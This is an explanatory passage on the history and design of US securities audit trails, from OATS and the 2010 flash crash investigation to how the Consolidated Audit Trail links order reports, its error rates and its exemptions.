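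NASD's *SEC Approves New Order Audit Trail System (OATS)* (1998) gives the schedule for introducing the system. Market makers and electronic trading networks had to report first, starting with electronic orders. Other firms had to report electronic orders from August 1999, and reporting of orders taken by hand was to follow in July 2000. Firms had to synchronize their computer clocks by August 1998, before any reporting began, and their mechanical clocks, such as those that stamped paper tickets, by July 1999.

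A firm had to make a record each time it:

- received an order, or one of its own departments originated one;
- passed the order to another firm or department;
- changed, cancelled or executed the order.

Each record gave the time to the second. The record of a new order also included the stock, the number of shares, whether the customer wanted to buy or sell, any price limit, how long the order remained open, and any special instructions. The firm gave each order an identifier unique among the orders it received that day. It sent its records to NASD the same day, directly or through an agent, and remained responsible if the agent made a mistake.

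NASD then combined the order records with trade reports and market makers' quotes. In an invented example, a customer asks Broker E to buy 1,000 shares at the best available price, and Broker E passes the order to a market maker, Firm F.

| Time | Event | Where NASD finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 10:15:02 | Broker E receives the order | Broker E's OATS records |
| 10:15:04 | Broker E sends it to Firm F | Broker E's OATS records |
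| 10:15:05 | Firm F receives it | Firm F's OATS records |
| 10:15:08 | Firm F buys 1,000 shares for itself at $20.00 | Trade report |
| 10:15:40 | Firm F sells the customer 1,000 shares at $20.25 | Firm F's OATS records and trade report |

The combined records show that Firm F bought for itself three seconds after it received the customer's order, then sold to the customer at a higher price. A program could check every order on Nasdaq for this sequence, even if no one had complained.

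Both firms report the hand-off at 10:15:04, so NASD can compare their records. It can't do this when a firm receives a customer's order and cancels it without sending it anywhere.

### Faulty and missing records

NASD published a technical specification with the required file layout, the permitted values for each field, and procedures for giving firms feedback and letting them correct errors. A computer can reject a record on arrival if it lacks a required field or contains an impossible value. Other errors appear only when the regulator tries to combine records. If an order record shows an execution and no trade report matches it, the firm may have failed to report the trade or may have entered the wrong identifier. Someone has to find out which, because an unreported trade is also missing from the public tape.

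An order identifier was unique only within one firm and one day, so matching also required the correct date and firm symbol. If either was wrong, a correct identifier could match a different order or none.

Some firms sent nothing at all. In 2003 NASD filed a complaint alleging that one firm had failed to submit required OATS information on 191 consecutive business days, from September 1999 to June 2000, and on 35 more from October to December 2000. It also alleged that the firm had no adequate system for supervising its reporting. Because firms had to report daily, such a gap should have been much easier to notice than the dozen or so trades missing from a typical Citigroup blue sheet. But NASD filed the complaint at least two years after the last of those days.

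### A separate system for options

An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell something, such as 100 shares of a company, at a fixed price. In September 2000, the SEC took action against four options exchanges. It found in *Certain Activities of Options Exchanges* (2000) that they had avoided competing with one another by not listing many options that already traded on another exchange. It also found that they had failed to enforce their members' duties on handling orders and reporting trades, generally had no automated surveillance of order handling, and relied too heavily on complaints.

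The exchanges settled without admitting or denying the main findings. They agreed to build a consolidated options audit trail system (COATS) with the other options exchanges, and to synchronize their clocks within six months. They also committed to spend $77 million in 2000 and 2001 on the settlement's requirements, according to Investment Executive. COATS recorded orders, quotes and trades on the options exchanges, and later also covered exchanges that opened after the settlement.

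OATS and COATS both originated in SEC findings that self-regulatory organizations had neglected their duties. The settlements required better records of each market, but did not require those records to work with those of other markets.

The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change* (2006) extended OATS to unlisted shares that trade off-exchange. In 2011 FINRA extended it to all exchange-listed stocks. Exchanges in the New York Stock Exchange group then dropped their own audit trail requirements for firms that already reported to OATS, so these firms no longer had to report the same orders twice. FINRA retired OATS in 2021, once the CAT could replace it.

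### Why the records did not join

Even after 2011, OATS received data only from FINRA's members. According to Marcia Asquith (2026), FINRA's corporate secretary, it lacked activity on the exchanges themselves, exchange quotes, options, and orders that exchange market makers placed for their own accounts. FINRA carried out surveillance for some exchanges under contract and obtained their data through separate agreements. It had to check each exchange's data and convert them to a common form before its staff could use them.

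The conversion could not supply information that the original records lacked. Suppose a broker sends an exchange five orders within one second, each to buy 100 shares of the same stock at the same price for a different customer. The broker and the exchange use different order numbers, and the broker records times only to the second. There are 120 ways to pair the five broker records with the five exchange records, and only one is right. If the exchange filled two of the orders and the broker cancelled the other three, a regulator cannot tell whose orders traded. A shared order number would show which records match, and more precise times usually would too.

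OATS also left out customers' names. If a spoofer used two brokers, OATS would contain both brokers' orders but nothing to show that they came from the same person. A blue sheet request would identify the seller, but not whoever placed the false orders.

Schemes that used both shares and options were even harder to detect. A trader could buy options that gain value when a stock rises, then place misleading orders in the stock to push up its price. The share orders would appear in OATS and the options trades in COATS, with no common customer code. An investigator would need some reason to suspect that one person was behind both before comparing them.

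## The flash crash of 2010 and the demand for one record

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. SEC staff needed nearly five months to reconstruct the trading, because no single system held all the orders. The flash crash became the best-known argument for the CAT. But the SEC had begun work on a single audit trail before the crash, and part of the evidence was in the futures market, which the CAT still does not cover.

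### The afternoon of May 6

Prices fell for much of the day on worries about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was about 2.5% below the previous day's close of 10,868. The decline accelerated shortly after 2:40. The main indices lost about 5% in five minutes, according to the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the release accompanying the final Rule 613. The Dow reached a low of about 9,870 at 2:47, then recovered to close at 10,520. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) put the day's loss at 348 points.

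Most securities moved roughly in line with the indices. About 86% stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. But more than 300 stocks and exchange-traded funds lost over 60%, and some that had traded at $30 or more sold for a penny.

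The penny prices came from "stub quotes". Market makers had to display a buying price at all times, but could use one so low they never expected to trade at it. Once no higher buy orders remained, orders to sell at any price were filled at the stub quotes. The exchanges later cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from the 2:40 price.

### Rebuilding the order books

Trade reports showed how far prices had fallen, but not whether buyers had withdrawn first or sellers had overwhelmed them. To find out, the staffs needed a second-by-second record of each security's order book, which lists the unfilled buy and sell orders at every price.

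CFTC staff had the easier job because they were mainly studying one contract, which traded on a single exchange. The contract was the E-mini S&P 500 future, whose value follows an index of large US companies, and the exchange, CME, had the complete order book. By early July the staff could show that buy orders had thinned out for most of the day and almost vanished as prices plunged.

SEC staff had to do the same for thousands of stocks that traded on many venues. Blue sheets were little help. They still lacked trade times, and covering one stock for one day could take hundreds of requests. Four exchanges (Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange, NYSE Arca and BATS) could supply order book data. For the others, the staff tried to build order books from OATS and the exchanges' own audit trails.

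That attempt failed, partly because the staff could not reliably remove duplicates where a broker and an exchange had both recorded the same order. They also could not put events from different sources in the right sequence. In a five-minute crash, clocks that differ by a few seconds can make an effect appear to come before its cause.

The staff instead used the four exchanges' data, more than 5.3 billion records. Testing even a small change in how they combined the files took a lot of computer time. The finished reconstruction covered an estimated 90% of that day's orders and trades. It showed that buy orders disappeared from the E-mini before they disappeared from the stocks in the S&P 500 and from SPY, a fund that tracks the index.

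Regulators acted before this result was available. Exchanges soon began a trial of circuit breakers, which pause trading in a single stock after a sharp price move.

### The large sell order and its critics

The two staffs published their final report on September 30, 2010. They concluded that a large investor set off the crash in an already nervous market when it began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. They did not name the seller, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that other media had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. Waddell & Reed said it was one of many investors trading the contract and had not meant to disrupt the market.

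The investor used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. The joint report explains how the program's own selling could lead it to sell faster. If 100,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth among themselves and double the volume, the program sells 18,000, although no new buyers have arrived. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

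At 2:45:28, CME automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Many individual stocks kept falling, because the automated systems of firms that normally bought them had shut down or pulled back.

CME disputed the emphasis on one seller. It pointed out that the investor's orders made up less than 9% of E-mini volume while the program ran, and that the investor sold more than half of the contracts after the price had turned upward. The joint report's figures support the second point, because the program had sold only about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts when the price reached its low. But those 35,000 sales came before the low, so they may still have helped cause it.

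The preliminary report had listed other possible causes. Stop-loss orders, which automatically sell once a price falls to a set level, may have triggered one another. Some exchanges had slowed trading in certain stocks while other exchanges did not, and two exchanges had stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca because it was responding slowly. These may explain why some stocks fell much further than others, but they less easily explain why buy orders vanished from the futures market first.

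### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from his parents' house in west London. The US Justice Department and the CFTC accused him of spoofing. His program placed large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price approached, so they suggested heavy selling but rarely traded.

Sarao ran this program for more than two hours on May 6, 2010, until about 2:40 p.m. New York time, according to the CFTC. At times his orders made up between 20% and 29% of the visible sell orders in the contract. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a British prison and a year of home confinement.

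The plea established that Sarao had spoofed the market, but not that he had caused the crash. The CFTC argued that his orders had contributed to the imbalance between sellers and buyers. But he had used the program on many other days without a crash, and he switched it off just before the steepest fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the entire E-mini order book at millisecond intervals. They concluded that Sarao's orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the data fitted the joint report's account of a large sell order in a fragile market.

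The joint report did not mention Sarao's spoofing, even though the CFTC could obtain every order in the contract and the account behind it. In the first weeks, its staff had concentrated on the ten largest accounts on each side of the market, ranked by net trades or holdings. This ranking does not pick out a trader whose largest orders never trade. A complete record would therefore have led investigators to Sarao only if someone had searched it for large orders that kept moving away from the price.

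Even if the CAT had existed in 2010, it would not have contained his futures orders. According to Asquith, it currently covers exchange-listed securities, including options, and unlisted shares that trade off-exchange. Futures are outside the SEC's jurisdiction. An investigator who suspects that someone used futures to move share prices still has to obtain the futures records separately, and cannot rely on the CAT's customer code to find the same trader in them.

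### A rule already in preparation

The SEC started work on the CAT before the flash crash, probably in about 2009. In July 2012 an SEC commissioner, Elisse Walter, said that the agency had taken three years to reach a final rule. The length of the proposal also points to earlier work. The SEC proposed Rule 613 on May 26, 2010, only 20 days after the crash, and the proposal, *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010), filled more than 50 pages of the Federal Register. Lawyers and regulators still often present the CAT as a response to the crash. The law firm Dechert's *SEC Enhances Market Oversight With Adoption of Consolidated Audit Trail Rule*, for example, describes it as the result of efforts stemming from the crash and later events.

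The need for better data predated the crash by decades. In *Smart Regulation*, Aguilar (2012), a fellow commissioner, cited a 1980 SEC report that had called for a comprehensive surveillance system. In 1990, Congress gave the SEC authority to monitor large traders, and a Senate report noted that blue sheets were unsuited to reconstructing a market. Aguilar had argued for better surveillance data in a speech three weeks before the crash.

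The flash crash made the need for a single record of trading urgent and visible. Walter (2012) recalled in *Opening Remarks Regarding the Adoption of Final Rules* that the public "was astonished to learn" that the SEC had no direct, timely access to basic market data.

### From the proposal to the final rule

Rule 613 required the SROs to write a joint plan for a database, and the SEC would then approve or reject the plan. The SEC loosened several requirements between the proposed rule and the final one.

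| Subject | Proposal, May 2010 | Final rule, July 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| When firms report orders | In real time | By 8 a.m. on the next trading day; the plan may not set an earlier deadline |
| Format of reports | One electronic format for everyone | The SROs choose, but regulators must receive the data in one format |
| Following an order | The same identifier on every report about an order | The database must be able to link the reports |
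| Identifying the customer | The account's ultimate owner and the person who makes its trading decisions | The account holder and anyone authorized to give trading instructions |
| SROs' deadline for the plan | 90 days | 270 days |
| Small brokers' deadline for starting to report | Two years after the plan takes effect | Up to three years |

Only two of the 56 commenters opposed the proposal outright, but many objected to real-time reporting. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), which represents brokers, estimated that it could cost each firm millions of dollars. SIFMA preferred next-day reporting but said a delay of 10 to 15 minutes would be much less disruptive than real-time reporting.

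Markets Media reported that the SEC had bowed to "intense industry lobbying". An SEC spokesman said that the audit trail could achieve most of its benefits without the costs and risks of real-time reports.

Receiving the data the next morning would be a big improvement on five months for reconstructing a crash, and could also be fast enough to stop some frauds. The SEC described schemes in which traders move their profits abroad as soon as their trades settle, which at the time usually took three days. If an SRO spotted such a scheme quickly, the SEC could ask a court to freeze the money. This was rarely possible under OATS, because FINRA usually waited five business days for errors to be corrected before it looked for misconduct involving several firms. A next-morning deadline would help stop these frauds only if the new system also dealt with errors faster.

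Estimates of the cost varied widely. In 2010 the SEC put it at about $4 billion to create the system and $2.1 billion a year. SIFMA replied that recording options quotes in real time could alone cost more than $2.1 billion. Noetic Partners, a technology firm, thought a working system could be ready within months for an initial cost of under $100 million.

The SEC had based its $4 billion estimate on the average cost of building very large market systems from scratch. After relaxing the requirements, it decided this method might no longer be suitable. It gave no new estimate and postponed its analysis of the system's costs and benefits until the SROs had submitted a detailed plan.

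### Two votes for a stronger rule

The SEC adopted Rule 613 on July 11, 2012, by a vote of three to two, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Consolidated Audit Trail Rule*. Commissioners Walter and Aguilar voted against it because they thought it was too weak.

Walter objected that the rule set few minimum standards for accuracy, speed and reliability, though the SROs had to discuss all three in their plan. She particularly disliked the ban on reporting deadlines before 8 a.m. Brokers' systems could already send a regulator an automatic "drop copy" of each order message as it occurred, and she thought this might be faster, more accurate and cheap. Under the final rule, the SROs could accept drop copies from brokers who volunteered them but could not require them.

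She also pointed out that an account holder might be a trading firm, whose name would not reveal which person controlled the trading. And she feared that without firm instructions the SROs would make only small improvements to OATS, since many of their existing audit trails, including OATS, had come from enforcement settlements.

Aguilar focused on the requirement for a single joint plan. The SEC expected the SROs to negotiate a workable compromise, but Aguilar thought the largest SROs would dominate the negotiations. He wanted groups of SROs to submit competing plans so that the SEC could compare their designs and costs. The majority's approach gave the SROs more freedom to find a cheaper design, but it also meant the SEC adopted the rule without knowing what the system would look like or cost.

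### MIDAS

The SEC got better order book data before the CAT was ready. In January 2013 it began using MIDAS (the Market Information Data Analytics System), which combines public and commercial data feeds and came from Tradeworx, a trading and technology firm. At first, MIDAS collected about a billion records a day, timestamped to the microsecond.

With MIDAS, SEC staff can see the orders displayed on stock exchanges, any later changes or cancellations, and trades on and off the exchanges. They can rebuild the displayed order book for thousands of stocks at any moment, which was much of the work that took them five months in 2010. They can also measure how quickly traders cancel orders and how many orders they place for each trade.

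The feeds do not identify customers. In the earlier spoofing example, MIDAS would show someone posting and cancelling orders for 15,000 shares, and a sale of 1,000 shares in between, but staff could not tell whether the same person was responsible for both. They also could not see hidden orders that never traded, orders inside dark pools, or anything that happened before an order reached an exchange.

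## How the Consolidated Audit Trail records and links an order

The CAT covers much of what MIDAS leaves out, because brokers as well as exchanges report to it. Each firm reports only what it did with an order. FINRA CAT, a FINRA subsidiary that runs the database for the SROs, joins these reports into a single history of the order by matching order numbers. The matching depends on different firms recording the same number in the same way.

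### What firms report

FINRA CAT's *CAT Reporting Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026) defines dozens of events that brokers must report. For shares, the main ones are:

- a new order, which a broker receives from a customer or creates for itself;
- an order route, when a broker sends all or part of an order to another firm or an exchange;
- an order acceptance, when a firm takes in an order that someone else has routed to it;
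- a change to an order, or its cancellation;
- a trade;
- an order fulfillment, when a broker fills a customer's order with shares from a separate order of its own;
- an allocation, when a broker places the shares in a customer's account after the trade.

Exchanges report what happens to an order on their own systems.

The report of a new order must include its material terms: the security, the number of shares, whether the customer is buying or selling, any price limit, how long the order stays open, whether a sale is short, and any special handling instructions. The report of an options order must also include the strike price and expiration date. The broker adds a code for the customer's account, but not the account number or the customer's name.

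Brokers report the terms from their own point of view. If a customer offers up to $20.00 a share and the broker sends the order on with a limit of $19.98, the new order report gives $20.00 and the route report gives $19.98. Both are correct, and the difference shows a regulator what the broker decided.

Alternative trading systems, including dark pools, must report more than other brokers. With each order event, they report the best public bid and offer at that moment (or another reference price they used), the data feed that supplied the price, and a sequence number from the program that matches buyers with sellers. An examiner can use these to check a dark pool's prices against the quotes it was using.

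### Clocks

Brokers must report electronic events to the millisecond. If their systems record finer times, they report those, down to the nanosecond. For an order that arrives by telephone, email or instant message, a broker can give the time to the second. If someone then enters the order in an electronic system, the broker must also report the time of that entry to the millisecond.

The accuracy of a timestamp depends on the clock that produced it. The SROs' joint plan for the CAT requires most brokers' clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of the time kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Exchanges' clocks must stay within 100 microseconds, a limit 500 times stricter.

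Suppose one broker sends an order at exactly 10:15:02.140, and another receives it five milliseconds later. If the sender's clock is 50 milliseconds fast, the sender records 10:15:02.190. If the receiver's clock is 50 milliseconds slow, the receiver records 10:15:02.095. The two reports then show the order arriving 95 milliseconds before it was sent, although both firms followed the rules.

FINRA CAT can still link the two reports, because its method does not use times. The tolerance matters more to an investigator who wants to know which of two brokers acted first. The recorded times show this only if the events were more than 100 milliseconds apart, and automated trading systems can do a lot in that time. Trading ahead of a customer is usually easier to judge, because it happens inside one firm, where the relevant times may come from the same clock.

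### From the first report to the linked record

The SEC set out the current timetable in its April 2026 request for comment. T+1 means the first trading day after the event, and all times are Eastern.

| Deadline | Step | For an order placed at noon on a Monday |
|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. on T+1 | Firms send their reports | Tuesday |
| Noon on T+1 | FINRA CAT tells firms about errors | Tuesday |
| 8 a.m. on T+2 | Regulators can use the raw data | Wednesday |
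| 8 a.m. on T+3 | Firms send their corrections | Thursday |
| 8 a.m. on T+6 | Regulators can use corrected and linked data | Tuesday of the following week |

A broker's trading day runs from 4:15 p.m. to 4:15 p.m., while an exchange's runs from midnight to midnight. An order that a broker receives at 11:40 p.m. on Monday counts towards Tuesday, so the report is due on Wednesday morning.

Brokers can upload files in batches during the day or all at once after the close, directly or through an agent. As FINRA CAT explains, each file then goes through four stages:

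1. FINRA CAT acknowledges the file and checks its name, within an hour at most.
2. It checks that the file is readable, that no earlier file has the same name, and that the sender has permission to report for the firm. This can take another two hours.
3. It checks each record for missing fields, impossible values and combinations that make no sense, within a further four hours.
4. It tries to link the records. By noon on T+1 it tells firms about duplicates, events out of sequence and records for which it found no match.

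FINRA CAT does not process a rejected file any further. When only some of a file's records have errors, it returns those records in a format the firm can correct and resend.

Some errors pass all four stages. For example, a record is still valid if the broker types a limit price of $20.10 instead of $20.01. If the broker notices the mistake itself, it must correct the record by the same deadline, 8 a.m. on T+3.

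The CAT's corrected and linked data are due on the sixth trading day, no sooner than FINRA usually began its searches across firms under OATS. That may be too late to stop some frauds before the traders move their profits abroad, as the SEC hoped to do in 2012. Since May 2024, most US share trades have settled after one day, down from three in 2012, so a trader could have the money before regulators receive even the raw data. The data may still arrive in time to stop someone who repeats a scheme for weeks.

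### One order in ten reports

In an invented example, a customer asks Broker G to buy 1,000 shares at no more than $20.00. Broker G sends an order for 600 shares to Exchange Z and one for 400 to dark pool H. The exchange fills all 600. The dark pool fills 300, and just over a minute later the customer cancels the remaining 100.

| Time | Who reports | Event | Shares | Reporter's own order number | Route number |
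|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:15:02.110 | Broker G | New order | 1,000 | G-501 | |
| 10:15:02.140 | Broker G | Route to Exchange Z | 600 | G-501 | R-71 |
| 10:15:02.141 | Broker G | Route to dark pool H | 400 | G-501 | R-72 |
| 10:15:02.142 | Exchange Z | Acceptance | 600 | Z-330 | R-71 |
| 10:15:02.143 | Exchange Z | Trade at $20.00 | 600 | Z-330 | |
| 10:15:02.144 | Dark pool H | Acceptance | 400 | H-904 | R-72 |
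| 10:15:02.860 | Dark pool H | Trade at $19.99 | 300 | H-904 | |
| 10:16:30.000 | Broker G | Cancellation of the route to dark pool H | 100 | G-501 | R-72 |
| 10:16:30.004 | Dark pool H | Cancellation | 100 | H-904 | |
| 10:16:30.007 | Broker G | Cancellation of the customer's order | 100 | G-501 | |

No single number appears in all ten reports. FINRA CAT has to link them step by step, a method the plan calls a "daisy chain":

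- G-501 joins Broker G's five reports to one another.
- R-71 joins Broker G's route to Exchange Z's acceptance, and Z-330 joins that acceptance to the trade of 600 shares.
- R-72 joins Broker G's other route to dark pool H's acceptance, and H-904 joins that acceptance to the trade of 300 shares and the cancellation.

FINRA CAT then gives all ten reports the same new number, the CAT-Order-ID. A regulator with any one of them, such as the report of the trade at $19.99, can use this number to find the other nine. The dark pool's trade report also includes the seller's order number, which leads to the seller's side of the trade, and a number that links the report to the same trade on the public tape.

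Another broker might also have used route number R-71 that day, so FINRA CAT compares the date, stock, sender and destination as well as the route number. For orders sent to an exchange, it also compares the name of the connection the broker used. Different SROs sometimes assign the same short code to different firms, so brokers must put a unique registration number in front of the code. If two firms use several codes for each other, they must agree on which to report.

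This solves the OATS problem of telling apart identical orders sent within the same second, because each now has its own route number.

Broker G also reports that it placed 900 shares in the customer's account. This eleventh report is not part of the chain, because the plan does not require firms to link allocations to particular orders or trades. When a broker buys a large block for many customers, a regulator can see how many shares each account received but may not know which trades they came from.

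### One wrong character

Suppose dark pool H leaves out the hyphen and reports the route number as R72. The CAT NMS Plan's *For orders received electronically from another CAT Reporter*, a published answer to firms' questions, warns against this kind of mistake. If one firm sends an order as AB_0001, the receiving firm must report exactly AB_0001, or the audit trail breaks. FINRA CAT ignores leading zeros in a route number, but few other differences.

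A regulator who looked at the data before any correction would find two separate orders:

- a customer's order for 1,000 shares, of which 600 traded on Exchange Z, 100 were cancelled, and 300 went to dark pool H and have no recorded outcome;
- an order for 400 shares that reached dark pool H from Broker G, of which 300 traded and 100 were cancelled, with no customer behind it.

An investigator studying this one order could probably guess that the two belong together. A program searching the whole market would have more trouble, especially if Broker G had sent the dark pool dozens of similar orders that morning. A search for everything this customer bought would find only 600 of the 900 shares.

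By noon on Tuesday, FINRA CAT would tell the firms that it could not match the route with the acceptance. If dark pool H restored the hyphen by 8 a.m. on Thursday, regulators would find a complete chain the following Tuesday. A repair after the Thursday deadline would count as late. In September 2025, to save money, the SEC relaxed the requirements for reprocessing late records, so the records of an order repaired late are now more likely to stay unlinked.

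Reporting another order's number can unlink that order as well. If dark pool H reported R-73, and Broker G had used R-73 for a different order in the same stock to the same dark pool, two acceptances would have the same combination of fields. FINRA CAT treats every record with a duplicated combination as unlinked. The second order would then drop out of its chain too, although the firms had reported it correctly. This rule is inconvenient for the firms but probably safer than guessing, which would sometimes attribute one customer's trade to another.

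### When both sides report

FINRA CAT would find the missing hyphen because both Broker G and dark pool H report the hand-off. This is called two-sided reporting, and it applies when a broker sends an order to another broker or to an exchange.

Linking records also exposes missing reports. If dark pool H sent nothing, Broker G's record of routing the order there would have no match. FINRA CAT would report the error to Broker G, and to dark pool H as well because Broker G's record lists it as the destination. With the blue sheets, by contrast, regulators rarely had a second firm's version to compare, and Citigroup left 26,810 trades out of its answers over 15 years.

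Comparing two reports of the same event does not catch every misreport. As with OATS, if a broker cancels an order without sending it on, there is no second report to compare. If two firms agree to misreport an event in the same way, their records will match. And if a broker marks a route as rejected by its destination, FINRA CAT still looks for a match but does not report an error if it finds none.

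Many firms consider two-sided reporting wasteful, particularly for orders they send to exchanges. The SEC cites the FIA Principal Traders Group, which represents firms that trade with their own money and wants to end "duplicative reporting of orders and cancellations sent to exchanges". Citadel Securities, a large market maker, also wants the CAT to rely on exchanges' data where possible.

They have a reasonable point about the content of these reports. In the example, Exchange Z's acceptance already gives the stock, number of shares, sender and route number, and its time is more accurate than the one in Broker G's report. Most of Broker G's report repeats this information.

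But Broker G's route report is the only record that contains both G-501 and R-71. Without it, a regulator could see the customer's order and the trade on Exchange Z, but could not connect them. To drop the route report safely, the SEC would have to get the connection another way, for example by having brokers include their own order number in the message to the exchange. Changing those messages could cost firms more than the reports do.

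The SEC made a large exception in 2016 when it exempted options market makers, who constantly update their prices in thousands of options, from reporting those quotes. The exchanges report them instead. This works fairly well because a market maker's own quotes have no customer order behind them to link.

The SEC has asked whether two-sided reporting makes the data materially more accurate, whether it has uses that one-sided reporting does not, and whether the answer should depend on the product. FINRA CAT could help answer the first question by counting the errors it found only because two reports disagreed. If almost all of those errors involved orders sent between brokers, the case for dropping reports of orders sent to exchanges would be stronger.

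### Error rates

The SROs' plan, which the SEC approved in 2016, set an initial maximum error rate of 5%. Brokers' error rates are now much lower. FINRA CAT's *Monthly CAT Update Newsletter* (2026) gives the rates for July, and earlier issues give those for June and March.

| Month in 2026 | Shares | Options |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.4606% | 0.1420% |
| June | 0.1789% | 0.2010% |
| July | 0.0904% | 0.0528% |

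The error rate is the number of compliance errors in brokers' reports divided by the number of records processed. For shares, it was about 4,600 errors per million records in March and about 900 in July. FINRA CAT also sends each firm a monthly report card that compares it with similar firms.

A low error rate per record can still leave a noticeable number of orders with faulty records, because one error can break a whole chain. Eight of the ten reports in the example come from Broker G and dark pool H, which is also a broker-dealer. If each of those eight had an independent 0.4606% chance of an error, about one in 28 such orders would contain at least one. At July's rate, about one in 139 would.

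Errors are unlikely to be independent. A coding mistake at one firm can affect millions of its records while other firms' data remain clean, as happened repeatedly with the blue sheets. A market-wide average can therefore look excellent even when the data from the firm a regulator is investigating are very poor. The regulator would learn more from that firm's own report card.

The rate also excludes mistakes that nobody has found. A wrong but plausible price, or a customer's order that a broker never recorded, produces no error message. Firms can report their own mistakes of this kind on a FINRA CAT form. In April the SEC asked whether it should hold the CAT to a specified error rate, and how to calculate one. A useful target would have to include some check of reports against firms' own books, because under the present formula a record that passes the tests improves the rate whether or not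 it is true.

### What the CAT does not record or link

The SEC has agreed to several gaps because it judged that filling them would cost too much, at least for now.

Floor trading is the oldest way of trading and one of the hardest to record. On the floors that some options exchanges still run, brokers call out orders and market makers call back prices. Until July 31, 2030, firms do not have to report market makers' spoken quotes, or brokers' spoken announcements of orders already in an electronic system. The SROs wanted to exclude both permanently, and they dispute that the plan ever required such reports.

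In June 2025 the SEC decided that the SROs had not justified a permanent exclusion. Opponents of reporting had suggested that every floor firm would need to hire a full-time employee solely to report to the CAT. The SEC replied that there should be cheaper methods, since floor traders already carry handheld devices and exchanges already have rules for how they trade. It also noted that the cost estimates included spoken and manual dealing in brokers' offices, which is much less organized and harder to record. It has since asked whether AI could help, and how to keep such a system from storing conversations unrelated to orders.

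For now, a regulator can see the trade and the customer's order, but not the prices that market makers called out and the broker turned down. Those prices would help show whether the customer got a good deal.

Some electronic quotes are missing for a similar reason. Before a large trade, a broker may ask several dealers for a price. A dealer has to report its answer if the answer commits it to trade without any further step on its part, but not if it would still have to confirm before a trade could happen. The SEC granted this exemption in January 2026, with no end date. It concluded that the information was not worth the difficulty and cost of collecting it, and noted that regulators would still see any later order that led to a trade.

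That is true of the winning dealer, but if another dealer offered a better price that was subject to confirmation and the broker ignored it, the CAT will not show this. An examiner who suspects it has to ask the broker for its records, as examiners did before the CAT.

Another exemption covers port-level settings. A port is a broker's connection to a trading venue. The broker can attach an instruction to the port that applies to every order sent through it, such as telling an exchange not to send its orders on to other exchanges. The instruction is one of the order's material terms, so the rules originally required both the broker and the venue to report it. In November 2023 the SEC excused brokers from reporting six such settings on orders they send to exchanges. In January 2026 it extended the exemption to all port-level settings and to ports at dealers and alternative trading systems.

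The receiving firm or exchange must still report the setting, so the information remains in the CAT. But a regulator can no longer compare the two sides' versions. Suppose a customer complains that an exchange should have sent an order elsewhere for a better price, and the exchange's report shows a "do not route" setting. The broker's report may not confirm that setting. The SEC accepted this because the settings are not normally part of the messages that brokers send, and brokers do not have them in their records. Many firms argue that port settings were never reportable.

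The last of these exemptions breaks the link between customers' orders and the orders that brokers send to the market for them. A broker might receive orders for 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 shares from three customers and combine them into one order for 10,000, called a representative order. The broker should report which customers' orders it combined. But some brokers take in customers' orders on one system and trade on another, with no direct connection between the two, and they do not have to report the link until January 2028.

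A regulator can then see the three customers' orders and the order for 10,000 shares, but not how they are linked. This makes it harder to check whether the broker divided the shares fairly, or whether it included an order of its own and gave itself the best prices.

The exemption was due to end in July 2023, but the SEC has extended it five times, according to the revision history in FINRA CAT's specifications. Firms say there is still no way to report the link for some kinds of representative order. After so many extensions, a firm that delays connecting its systems has good reason to expect another.

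Other chains end when a broker sends an order to a foreign firm that does not report to the CAT, because there is no report from that firm to match with the broker's. SIFMA (2026) warns that the same could happen with tokenized shares (digital tokens that represent company shares). If the SEC allows people to trade them without a broker or an exchange, nobody would have to report those trades to the CAT. Someone could then manipulate a share price in one market and profit in the other, and the CAT would contain the trades from only one of them.

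The CAT also no longer has to link orders to the public quotes at the time, although it must still give regulators both. Regulators' staff who want to check whether a broker got a good price must match orders and quotes themselves, except where a dark pool has already included the quotes in its reports.

### Simplifying the reports

Brokers and regulators both want simpler reporting, but they disagree about what to remove. According to the SEC, SIFMA has called the specifications "unnecessarily large and complex" and wants to reduce them to essential events, errors and fields. In its 2026 letter, SIFMA supports the SROs' review of the reporting requirements but objects to savings at the CAT that create more work for its members. It also complains that brokers still have to answer blue sheet requests for trades they have already reported to the CAT.

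Asquith, writing for FINRA, agrees that each requirement should be worth its cost. But she argues that an audit trail should cover every venue where a security trades, and that CAT data have reduced how much information FINRA has to request from firms before an examination. On that view, firms would spend some of what they saved from a dropped field on answering questions by hand.

In 2025 the SROs asked for views on a plan to shorten the correction process. FINRA CAT would have reported linkage errors only twice, at 8 a.m. on T+2 and again 24 hours later, which would have saved computing time. Firms could still have sent corrections afterwards, but FINRA CAT would have marked them late and would not have told firms whether the corrections had worked. Industry representatives objected that firms would have less time to find and fix mistakes, and the SROs worried that the data would become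 less accurate. The SROs did not formally propose the change.

A common format might help both sides more. Brokers and exchanges already send most orders to each other in a standard message format called FIX, and the sender's and recipient's copies of a message should contain the same order number, including any hyphens. But FINRA CAT accepts reports in a range of formats and has to convert them, which the SEC says can cause problems when staff interpret the data. SIFMA and the Financial Information Forum suggested in 2023 that two-sided reporting might have worked better if firms had produced their reports directly from FIX messages rather than from downstream systems.

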